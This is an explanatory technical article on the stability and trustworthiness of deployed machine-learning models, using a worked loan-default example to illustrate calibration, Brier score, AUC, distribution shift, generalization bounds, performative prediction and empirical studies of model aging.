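# Stability and Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Models Across Deployment Conditions

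## What stability and trustworthiness mean for a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a program that takes patterns an algorithm found in past examples and applies them to new cases. A model's *stability* is the extent to which its performance and main operating characteristics stay within stated limits over time and across conditions. *Trustworthiness* is broader and means that people have good reason to rely on the model for a stated use. People disagree about whether a high rate of correct outputs is enough to justify that reliance.

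Stability and trustworthiness both matter when deciding whether to deploy a model, that is, to use it on real cases. Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts loan defaults. It tests the model on several thousand past loans that were not used to build it, finds that the predicted risks match the recorded defaults, and starts using it. Two years later a recession begins, and borrowers default twice as often as the model predicts. The model has not changed and the bank ran the test correctly, but the test covered loans from better years. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) describe the general problem in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, written for the ACPR, France's banking and insurance supervisor. They write that test data almost inevitably differ from the data a model receives in use, even when developers deliberately take test cases from a later period or a different population.

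How much stability and trustworthiness matter depends on the use. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out that an odd word in an automatic translation does little harm, while a comparable error in a medical diagnosis or a self-driving car may be impossible to undo. For uses where errors may be irreversible, they want evidence that the model is fit for the task before it goes into service.

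### Training, test and deployment data

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of a model into four stages. In the data management stage, developers collect and clean examples and set some aside for checking. During model learning, they choose a type of model and a *loss function*, a formula for the model's error on the training data, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce that error. In model verification, developers run the trained model on the examples they set aside and calculate its *generalization error*, the error on cases it did not learn from. If that error exceeds the limit in the requirements, they go back to collect more data or train again. In the deployment stage, engineers build the model into a working system, monitor it and update it.

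Examples are set aside to check for *overfitting*. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) explain that a complex model with few training examples may memorize them instead of learning anything general. Its low error on the training data would then be little evidence of how well it performs on new data.

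The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines terms for these kinds of data. Developers use *validation data* to tune the model during training and *test data* to assess the final model. The test data share no cases with the training or validation data. *Production data*, or deployment data, are what the system receives in operation. Adel and colleagues use "validation" in an older sense from software engineering, where validation checks that a system solves the user's actual problem and verification checks that it meets its specification. The bank's model could pass verification, because the specification called for accuracy on past loans, and fail validation, because the bank needed accuracy in a downturn.

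A test score is an average over one sample of cases from one period, measured against recorded answers that may be wrong. ISO/IEC use "ground truth" for the label attached to a case and add that the label need not match the real-world value. If a bank extends a struggling borrower's loan and records no default, the test counts a prediction that the borrower would repay as correct.

Developers can bring testing closer to deployment conditions with an *out-of-time test*, which uses data from after the training period. For example, they might train a model on loans from 2020 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. This shows how the model performs in only one later year, which may have been calm.

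### A loan model and three ways to score it

A small example illustrates the scores. Of 1,000 borrowers, 800 have a steady income and default at a rate of 5%, while the other 200 have an irregular income and default at a rate of 20%. The model's only input is the type of income, and it predicts exactly these rates.

| Income | Borrowers | Defaults | Predicted risk | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
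| Steady | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Irregular | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.1600 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% (average) | 0.0700 |

The average prediction weights each group by its share of borrowers:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

Eighty of the 1,000 borrowers default, so the average prediction is right, and the prediction within each group is also right. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called *calibration*.

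The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower is better. A borrower with steady income defaults with probability 0.05, which leaves a difference of 0.95, and repays with probability 0.95, which leaves a difference of 0.05. The same reasoning applies to irregular income:

Steady: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

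Irregular: 0.20 × 0.80² + 0.80 × 0.20² = 0.1600

All: 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.1600 = 0.0380 + 0.0320 = 0.070

A score of 0.070 is meaningful only when compared with another score. A model that gave every borrower the same 8% chance of default would score 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so knowing the type of income improves the score by only 0.0036. The remaining error exists because we cannot tell from income type which 40 of the 800 steady earners and which 40 of the 200 irregular earners will default.

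The third measure, *AUC*, depends only on how the model ranks borrowers. It is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The example has 80 defaulters and 920 repayers, which makes 73,600 pairs. In 30,400 pairs, the defaulter has irregular income and the repayer has steady income, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 36,800, both have the same type of income, so they tie. The AUC is therefore (30,400 + 18,400) ÷ 73,600, or about 0.66.

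### What can change between the test and the use

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, more applicants may have irregular incomes while each group keeps its old default rate. Under *concept drift*, that relation changes, as when borrowers with irregular incomes begin to default more than 20% of the time. Data are *stationary* if the probability distribution that generates them does not change over time. Stationarity rules out both kinds of change within one population, but not differences between populations, such as those a bank may encounter when it uses its model in another country.

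Other weaknesses are present on the first day of use. *Selection bias* means that the cases in the data do not represent the cases the model will handle. A bank's repayment records, for example, cover only the applicants it approved. A *shortcut* is an irrelevant feature that predicts the outcome in the training data. If one branch lent mostly in a town whose largest employer closed, the model may treat that branch's code as a sign of risk, and the code will be misleading once the branch serves other customers.

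### Reliability, robustness and trustworthiness in two standards

Engineers had terms for dependable performance long before machine learning, and the two best-known sets of definitions adapt them differently. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee behind standard 22989, lists the standard's terms. The American counterpart is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

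| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Consistent intended behavior and results | Performing as required, without failure, for a set period and under set conditions |
| Robustness | Keeping the same level of performance under any circumstances | Keeping the same level of performance under a variety of circumstances |
| Trustworthiness | Meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Seven characteristics, with "valid and reliable" as the base |

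NIST's definition of reliability includes a time period and a set of conditions, both of which the ISO/IEC definition lacks. NIST extends the period to the system's whole lifetime, which brings its "reliability" close to what this report calls stability. However, the phrase "without failure" suits a pump, which either runs or doesn't, better than a prediction model. When a borrower with a predicted risk of 5% defaults, the model has not failed, since one in twenty such borrowers is expected to default. Failure shows only across many cases, and someone has to decide how large a gap between predicted and actual default rates counts as failure.

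The ISO/IEC definition of robustness requires a system to maintain its performance under "any circumstances", which a developer can never demonstrate because no test can cover them all. NIST's wording, "a variety of circumstances", is testable once somebody lists them. In this reference, robustness means that performance holds when inputs or operating conditions differ from those of training. NIST also expects a system to minimize potential harm to people in unexpected settings, and warns that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, classifies robustness as part of reliability (ISO/IEC, 2023), so a supplier's claim that a system is "reliable" may or may not cover performance under changed conditions.

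The two documents define trustworthiness differently. The ISO/IEC definition requires a model to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that can be verified. A model that performs well doesn't meet this definition if no outsider can verify it, while a model of which people expect little could meet it easily. NIST lists the characteristics a trustworthy system needs: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, transparency and accountability, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. It treats validity and reliability as necessary and considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. On this account, an unstable model cannot be trustworthy, and a stable one can still be untrustworthy, for example because it leaks private data.

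Adel and colleagues add the practical difficulty that many of the other characteristics, unlike performance, have no agreed measures. For example, two clinicians may receive the same explanation of a diagnosis and disagree on whether it is sound.

Both documents are changing. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, called the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. An amendment to the ISO/IEC standard on generative AI is in preparation, and the catalog entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) lists the amendment's publication date as March 2027.

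### The ACPR's four principles and three sources of instability

The ACPR's scheme is narrower than either standard and more useful to someone who has to approve a model. It came out of 2019 workshops with a few volunteer firms that covered money-laundering alerts, credit scoring and home insurance quotes. Dupont and colleagues propose that firms judge a model on four principles.

*Appropriate data management* covers the input data and every operation before and after training, including steps to find and reduce unwanted bias. Firms should document all of it as thoroughly as the code. *Performance* covers both predictive measures such as AUC and business measures. Business measures need care because a model that maximizes revenue from insurance sales may steer customers toward products they do not need. *Stability* means that performance and the main operational characteristics remain consistent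 over time. *Explainability* has four increasingly detailed levels: a plain description of what the algorithm does, a justification of particular results, an approximate account of how it works, and a line-by-line review that would let an auditor replicate it. The required level depends on the audience and on what could go wrong.

Authors define terms in this last area differently. Here, *interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs, and a *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training.

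Dupont and colleagues compare the four principles to the points of a compass and note that a firm usually cannot maximize all of them at once. They most stress the conflict between performance and explainability, since a simpler algorithm is easier to explain but may predict less well. A firm can therefore meet every principle to an acceptable degree while falling short of the best it could achieve on each.

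They identify three sources of instability. The first is *temporal drift*, in which incoming data move away from the training data and performance declines, especially if nobody retrains the model. They advise firms to begin by monitoring the input data for structural changes. This is sound advice for covariate shift, but such monitoring can miss concept drift. If the bank's applicants look the same as before but default more often, a monitor that checks only applications will not detect the change.

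The second source is *weak generalization*, where the model was never good enough on new data and validation did not reveal it. Better design can reduce this weakness but not remove it, because no one can guarantee performance on data that do not yet exist. Continuous monitoring is therefore recommended here too.

The third source, *retraining*, is less obvious because retraining is also the usual remedy for drift. Each new version may give a different answer to the same application. If a customer contests a refusal from last spring, the bank has to reproduce a decision that its current model would no longer make. The paper suggests retraining less often where possible and archiving every version that has been in production. It also found that in 2020, models in use in the financial sector seldom took account of any of these three sources.

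### How to write a stability requirement

"The model must be stable" is not yet something a bank can check. It needs a metric, a tolerance, a set of conditions and a time horizon. For the loan model, a complete requirement could read:

> For each half-year of lending in the first three years of use, the share of borrowers who default within twelve months stays within two percentage points of the model's average prediction. This holds separately for borrowers with steady incomes and those with irregular incomes, in all regions where the bank now lends, at unemployment rates up to 10%, and without retraining.

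Whether a model appears stable can depend on the metric. Suppose a recession doubles both default rates, to 10% and 40%. The model still predicts 8% on average while 16% of borrowers default, so its calibration is badly off. Its AUC rises slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, because borrowers with irregular income are still the riskier group. A bank that uses the model only to pick the safest applicants might notice no problem, but one that sets interest rates or reserves from the predicted probabilities would lose money. The Brier score worsens from 0.070 to 0.130, though only 0.010 of that increase comes from the model's error. The rest arises because outcomes have become harder to predict, so even a model with the new rates exactly right would score 0.120.

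The *tolerance* has to be wider than the variation expected by chance. Among 400 borrowers with irregular income and a true default rate of 20%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would exceed the two-point tolerance in roughly three half-years out of ten. With 10,000 such borrowers, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points, and exceeding the tolerance almost certainly means that something has changed. A smaller lender must accept a wider tolerance or pool its loans over longer periods.

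The assurance applies only under the stated *conditions*. If unemployment reaches 12%, a large error does not breach the requirement, but the bank also has no assurance about the model's predictions. The conditions should also cover maintenance. *Reliability*, an entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, allows for preventive maintenance as part of the conditions in its definition of reliability. The nearest equivalent for a model is retraining, and a promise of three stable years without retraining is much stronger than one that allows monthly updates.

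A *horizon* can be measured in time or in use. ERA accepts units such as operating cycles or kilometers, and a lender could count loans. When outcomes are slow to appear, the horizon also determines how soon the model can be judged. If default is defined over twelve months, the bank cannot judge the first half-year of lending until eighteen months after launch. People choose all these figures, except where binding rules fix them. NIST leaves both the metrics and their thresholds to human judgment, and the bank that writes "two percentage points" is deciding how much error it will accept.

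## Stationary data and how model performance changes over time

Whether a bank can promise that a loan model will perform consistently for three years depends on how much its borrowers change in that time. The simplest assumption is stationarity, meaning that the distribution of the data stays the same over time. Most guarantees about test scores rely on this assumption or a stronger one. Real data seldom satisfy it exactly, so a bank needs to know how much worse its model performs when the assumption fails.

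### Strict and weak stationarity

A *stochastic process* is a sequence of random quantities in time order, such as the loans a bank makes week after week. The process is *strictly stationary* if shifting it in time leaves all its probabilities the same. Formally, for any times t₁, …, tₖ and any shift h, the values at t₁, …, tₖ have the same joint distribution as the values at t₁ + h, …, tₖ + h. When k = 1, this means a loan from 2022 and a loan from 2026 are equally likely to go to a borrower with irregular income and equally likely to end in default. When k = 2, the relationship between one month's defaults and the next month's also stays the same over time.

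*Weak stationarity* is less strict. It requires a constant mean, a finite variance, and a covariance between any two values that depends only on the time between them. A process can meet these conditions and still change in ways that matter to a lender. Suppose that in odd months half of all borrowers end the month €100 over budget and half end it €100 under. In even months, three quarters break even, an eighth end €200 over and an eighth end €200 under. The mean is zero and the variance is the same in every month, so if the months are independent, the series is weakly stationary. But if borrowers default when they overspend by €150 or more, nobody defaults in odd months and 12.5% default in even ones.

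Some kinds of non-stationary data are easier to model than others. New York's temperature has a different distribution on July 21 than on December 20, but the distribution for each date is similar from year to year, so a model with several years of data can learn the pattern. Share prices are harder to predict because each day's price is roughly the previous day's price plus a random step. The effect of each step persists, so the range of plausible prices widens the further ahead one forecasts.

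### What a test score guarantees if nothing changes

If the distribution stays the same, a test score carries over to later cases with a known margin of error. Take a fixed model and n independent test cases from the distribution that the model will meet in use. Call its true error rate R and its error rate on the test R̂. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance of a large gap between the two. Davenport and Romberg (2017) write it as

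P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being wrong, and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

For 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is √(3.689 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The result holds regardless of how the model works, and it applies to any score that lies between 0 and 1 on each case, including the Brier score.

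Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a figure of about 15,000 cases for a one-point margin. That figure guards against error in only one direction, and guarding against both takes about 18,400.

The margin is also wide compared with the differences that matter to a bank. The loan model's Brier score of 0.070 is only 0.0036 better than the score from predicting 8% for everyone. But the bank can compare the two models loan by loan, which cancels out much of the random variation. With 10,000 loans, the standard error of the difference is then less than 0.0005, so the small advantage would show up clearly.

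The guarantee depends on the cases being independent. If the 10,000 loans come from 100 towns with one big employer each, borrowers in the same town may default together. In the extreme case where each town's loans all succeed or all fail, the bank has 100 independent cases, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 13.6.

The margin also holds only if the bank settles on the model before looking at the test results. If the bank tests 20 finished models on the same loans and wants all 20 scores to fall within the margin, the margin rises to 1.8 points. If it designs later models after seeing how earlier ones scored, even this wider margin no longer holds, because the test data have influenced the design. Dive into Deep Learning calls this problem adaptive overfitting and recommends using a test set as rarely as possible.

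A bank can address both of these problems by collecting better test data, but that won't ensure the remaining assumption holds, that future cases come from the distribution it tested. With a million loans from 2023, the bank could estimate the model's error rate for that year almost exactly, but the rate for 2026 would be as uncertain as before.

### Two changes to the loan example

The effect of a change in the distribution depends on which part changes. In the loan example, the model correctly predicts a 5% default rate for the 800 steady earners and 20% for the 200 irregular earners. If the share of irregular earners rises to 40% while both default rates stay the same, the change is a covariate shift. It is concept drift if the mix stays the same but steady earners begin to default at a rate of 10%.

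| | Original | More irregular earners | Steady earners default more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Actual default rate | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Brier score | 0.070 | 0.0925 | 0.106 |
| Best possible Brier score from income type | 0.070 | 0.0925 | 0.104 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

After the first change, the Brier score is

0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.4 × 0.1600 = 0.0285 + 0.0640 = 0.0925

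The score is about a third worse because the bank now lends to more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Every predicted probability is still correct, and no other model with the same input could do better. The average prediction rises to 11% without any change to the model, because the 20% prediction now applies to more people.

After the second change, the score for steady earners is 0.10 × 0.95² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.0925, and the total is

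0.8 × 0.0925 + 0.2 × 0.1600 = 0.0740 + 0.0320 = 0.106

The bank expects 80 defaults per 1,000 loans and gets 120. The model is wrong here, but its Brier score is only slightly worse than the 0.104 that a model with the correct new rates would score. Even a model that ignored income and gave everyone a 12% risk would score 0.1056, slightly better than the old model.

Monitoring only the applications, which misses the second change, would also raise a false alarm over the first.

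### Bounding the error under a new distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a model's error can rise when it moves to new data. They call the distribution behind the training data the *source* and the distribution in use the *target*. Their first theorem is

target error ≤ source error + input distance + difference in labeling

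The *input distance* is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The *difference in labeling* is the average gap between the source and target outcome rates for the same input. The theorem holds with the smaller of the two averages, one over source inputs and the other over target inputs.

The theorem covers yes-or-no models, so suppose the bank uses the simplest one, which predicts that everyone will repay. This model is wrong about the 8% who default.

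| | Source error | Input distance | Difference in labeling | Upper bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More irregular earners | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Steady earners default more | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The bound has a separate term for each kind of shift. In lecture notes on a closely related bound, Tian (2024) labels the corresponding terms "covariate shift" and "posterior drift", another name for concept drift. In this example, the bound is exact for concept drift but very loose for the change in the mix of borrowers, because the input distance allows for the worst case, in which the model is wrong about every borrower of a previously rare type.

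The input distance has a practical defect too. For complicated inputs, nobody can estimate it reliably from a limited sample. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace it in a second theorem with a narrower measure, which counts only differences between distributions that could affect the rules under consideration. A developer can estimate it without knowing any outcomes, by training a classifier to tell old applications from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is close to zero. The second theorem reads

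target error ≤ source error + ½ estimated divergence + sampling term + λ

The *sampling term* accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from limited data. It shrinks as the bank collects more applications and grows with the flexibility of the set of rules. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the set achieves on source and target. If λ is large, no rule in the set works well on both, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for the target.

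With realistic numbers, the bound is too weak to use as a guarantee. Suppose the bank has 10,000 applications from before the change in mix and 10,000 from after, and considers every yes-or-no rule based on income type. The four terms are then roughly 0.08, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.19, so the bound is 0.73, while the actual error is 0.11.

The theorem is more useful for showing what a bank has to know. The bank can measure the first three terms on the day it launches the model, but λ depends on outcomes in the new population, which the bank learns only as borrowers repay or default. Ben-David and colleagues expect differences in labeling to be small in practice. That is much less reasonable for a loan model that enters a recession than for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is.

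### Discrepancy in a changing time series

Loans arrive one after another while the economy changes, so there may be no single source distribution to compare with the target. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, drop the assumption of stationarity altogether. They ask how large a model's expected error will be on the next case, given everything that has happened so far. Their bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

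next error ≤ Σ qₜ × (error at time t) + disc(q) + 2α + M‖q‖₂ √(2 ln(N/δ))

The *weights* qₜ determine how much each past case counts. M is the largest possible error on one case, and ‖q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. N measures how varied the candidate models are. It is the expected number of models needed to represent all the others to within a tolerance α. The *discrepancy*, disc(q), is the largest gap, over all candidate models, between the expected error on the next case and the weighted average of the expected errors on past cases. It is zero if the cases are independent and all come from the same distribution, and the weights add up to 1.

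Giving weight to older data makes the estimate more precise but pulls it toward past conditions. Suppose the bank has made 1,000 loans a year for four years, and the new default rates in the fourth year will continue. In each of the first three years, 8% of the loans defaulted, and in the fourth 12% did, after steady earners began to default more. If all four years count equally, the average default rate is 9%, three points below next year's rate, and the discrepancy is 0.03. If only the latest year counts, the discrepancy is zero, but the estimate uses a quarter of the data, so ‖q‖₂ doubles from 0.016 to 0.032 and the last term of the bound also doubles.

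Data can change without hurting a model, and discrepancy accounts for this. Kuznetsov and Mohri describe a process that moves around a ring of numbered positions, one step back with probability p and one step forward otherwise. If it starts from a known position, the process is not stationary, because its likely positions change over time. But if every candidate forecaster predicts a fixed weighted average of the two neighboring positions, each one's expected error is the same wherever the process is, so the discrepancy is zero. The discrepancy may not be zero if the candidates also include forecasters whose weights do not add up to 1, so whether a change matters depends on the models under consideration as well as the data.

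Nobody can measure the whole discrepancy in advance, because part of it depends on a case that has not happened yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri estimate the gap between the full history and the most recent stretch of data, and assume that the next case will resemble that recent stretch. They show that this is safe if the distribution changes only a little at each step. They also cite an older result by Barve and Long, which shows that if a distribution keeps drifting, some error remains however much data one collects. A sudden break, such as the start of a recession, violates the assumption when the bank most needs the estimate.

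### When the model changes the data

Sometimes the model itself changes the data, unlike in the example so far, where the borrowers changed for unrelated reasons. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures, which then slow the spread of the disease. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) formalizes this kind of feedback, writing D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers fit a model to the current data and deploying it shifts the data, so that the model is probably no longer the best one.

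In the loan example, the bank might charge more interest to people with a higher predicted risk, and the extra cost might push some of them into default. Suppose the default rate among irregular earners is 14% plus 0.3 times their predicted risk. If the model predicts 10%, then 17% default. After the bank retrains it on those results, it predicts 17%, and 19.1% default. The next version predicts 19.1%, and 19.7% default. The predictions settle at 20%, where the predicted and actual rates agree:

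0.14 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.20

Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point *performatively stable*. It has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. This is narrower than stability in the sense of keeping performance within stated limits, because the loss may still be unacceptably high.

A stable model's loss may also be higher than necessary. When the bank predicts a 20% default risk for irregular earners, the Brier score for that group is 0.16. If the bank instead predicted zero risk for all of them and charged them accordingly, 14% would default and the score would be 0.14. The second model is badly calibrated but scores better because preventing some defaults makes outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish performative stability from *performative optimality*, which means having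 the lowest loss once the model's own effect on the data is included.

Retraining does not always converge. If each extra point of predicted risk caused 1.2 extra points of default instead of 0.3, every round would move the prediction further from the balance point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the usual proofs of convergence require the data to respond only weakly to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss function. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that methods that update a model as each case arrives converge to performative stability however the data respond, provided their average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

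The same kind of loop occurs in predictive policing, recommendation systems and generative models trained on other models' output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize these loops. But a lender's fresh data still come from borrowers whose interest rates the previous model set.

### Evidence that models age

The theory allows almost any outcome, from no loss of performance to a collapse, so it takes experiments to show what usually happens. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, framed the question as one of *AI aging*, where a model's age is the time since its last training. They used 32 datasets:

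- delays to flights leaving 15 US airports
- next-day closing prices of 11 stocks
- patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities of one hospital
- next-day temperature and humidity in Basel

They paired each dataset with four common types of model: a penalized linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network. For each of the 128 pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random start date, trained the model on the preceding year of data and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They then divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

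"Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models" (Vela et al., 2022) reports degradation in 91% of the model-dataset pairs tested. In some pairs, the error grew gradually. In others, the model performed well for a year or more and then failed abruptly. Some models' median error stayed low while the gap between their better and worse results widened, which a monitor that tracks only average error would miss. Some errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle even though the original data had no visible seasonal pattern.

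Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift can trigger model aging but does not fully explain it. Their best evidence comes from a single dataset, on which the neural network began to degrade after about a year while the linear regression stayed accurate. The drift was the same for both models, so the choice of model also matters.

That claim is weaker than saying that aging is a separate phenomenon. If neither the mix of cases nor their outcomes changed between training and use, a fixed model's expected error could not rise. The data have to change first, and the model then determines how much the change increases the error, much as in Kuznetsov and Mohri's account of discrepancy. Random start dates do not reduce the changes that build up between training and use, although Vela and colleagues also argue that they minimize the effect of drift. For example, if a share price wanders, it wanders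 about as far in the year after March 2015 as in the year after June 2017.

Their choice of data also raises doubt, because they excluded series with abrupt changes or gaps, a much weaker condition than stationarity that share prices easily meet. If a price moves by independent daily steps, its typical distance from the starting point after 250 trading days is about 16 times the typical daily step. Because a random forest averages past outcomes, one trained on a year of prices cannot predict a price above that year's highest. Its errors therefore grow as soon as the price leaves that year's range.

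However, the stocks cannot account for the whole result. They make up 44 of the 128 pairs, and even if all 44 degraded, roughly 86% of the other 84 must have degraded too. Those 84 are less varied than they look, since 60 of them concern flight delays in one country, where a single storm can disrupt many airports.

The 91% figure is also hard to interpret because Vela and colleagues don't say how large a rise in error counts as degradation. A relative rise in error also doesn't show whether a model is still good enough. They selected pairs in which the model initially explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the outcome. If the variance stays the same and the error doubles, a model that explained 90% now explains 80% and may still be useful, while one that explained 70% now explains only 40%.

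### Whether later data are simply harder

A model's error ratio may rise even if the model stays perfectly calibrated. In the loan example, the growth in irregular earners raises the Brier score from 0.070 to 0.0925, a ratio of 1.32, although every predicted probability is still correct. Under Vela and colleagues' measure, this increase counts as aging.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose a way to separate the two causes of declining accuracy. They divide an old model's accuracy on later data by the accuracy of a model freshly trained for that period. If both models do badly, the task has become harder, whereas if only the old one does, it is out of date. Their objection is to a set of benchmarks called Wild-Time, but it also applies to the study by Vela and colleagues.

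One of their tests has models classify American high school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013 as male or female. A model trained on portraits from around 1970 was about 99% accurate on portraits from its own period and 77% accurate on later ones. Its accuracy on the later portraits was about 90% of that of freshly trained models, which implies that the fresh models reached only about 86%. About 13 of the 22 points lost are therefore due to the later portraits being harder to classify, and the other 9 to the model being out of date.

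Old models can still show a decline after the correction. On satellite images of land use, the old models from the six methods had between 43% and 80% of a fresh model's accuracy, which means much of the decline was real.

Dividing a model's score by that of a newly trained model can also hide a costly error, so the comparison needs a calibration check as well. When borrowers with steady incomes begin to default more, the old loan model scores 0.106 and a newly trained one scores 0.104. The ratio is only 1.02, yet the bank has underestimated its defaults by a third.

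*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports less aging than Vela and colleagues found, in models that forecast processor and memory use on eight machines at the Dutch bank ING. The researchers trained each model on about ten weeks of data from 2023 and, in one part of the experiment, never updated it. They measured error relative to a simple forecast that repeats the previous value, which partly adjusts for periods when the series is harder to predict. In most cases the error stayed roughly constant, but it rose gradually for memory use on five of the eight machines. On another machine, the error for processor use jumped in the first weeks and then fell again, apparently because the data returned to their earlier pattern.

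The study covers only 16 series over nine months, which is too little to overturn the earlier result. But it is evidence against the assumptions that decline is inevitable and that a model that has become worse will stay worse.

### Clinical models over time

Hospitals keep long records of the same kinds of decisions, so medicine is a good place to study how model performance changes over years. Nestor and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on older intensive care records and tested them on later ones. All the models performed worse over time, with the sharpest drop when the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008. The AUC of a random forest that predicted deaths fell by 0.29. When the researchers grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts that kept their meaning across both systems, it fell by only 0.06. Much of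 the apparent change in patients therefore came from how staff recorded their conditions.

Slower changes can leave a model's ranking intact while its probabilities become inaccurate. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance for nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, largely because kidney injury had become less common. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. This supports Vela and colleagues' point that models age differently on the same data, although here the neural network was among the more stable ones.

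The performance of larger models trained on more varied records seems to decline less over time, though it still declines. Guo and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, trained models on the health records of up to 1.8 million patients, then adapted them to tasks such as predicting readmission. On the tasks where performance declined, AUC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years for one of these models, compared with 7% for a conventional regression.

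### Weather models and record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting is a different test because the climate changes but the laws of physics do not. AI weather models learn from past records, and a warming climate produces temperatures that those records do not contain.

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained one version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data with Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed. Both forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so an average score over all weather would not have revealed that the second version could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. It had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill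 in that basin, so it could transfer what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found a similar weakness without altering the training data. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made smaller errors than several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models tended to predict temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger the more an event exceeded the old record.

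AI models have nonetheless become some of the best tools for forecasting hurricanes. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths.

These results are compatible because a seasonal average consists mostly of storms that resemble earlier ones, and a storm's path depends largely on wind patterns that are common in past data. Sun and colleagues also tested an older, different model, so their result does not establish that DeepMind's would fail on an unprecedented storm. A forecaster who has to warn of a record storm still needs separate evidence about such storms, because a good season does not show that the model can predict them.

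### Whether stability requires stationarity

A model can be stable on data that are not stationary. The loan model's predictions stay correct for each group when the share of irregular earners doubles, and the linear regression in Vela and colleagues' study stayed accurate on drifting data. Whether a change matters also depends on the performance measure. The change in the mix of borrowers would breach a limit on the Brier score but not one on calibration.

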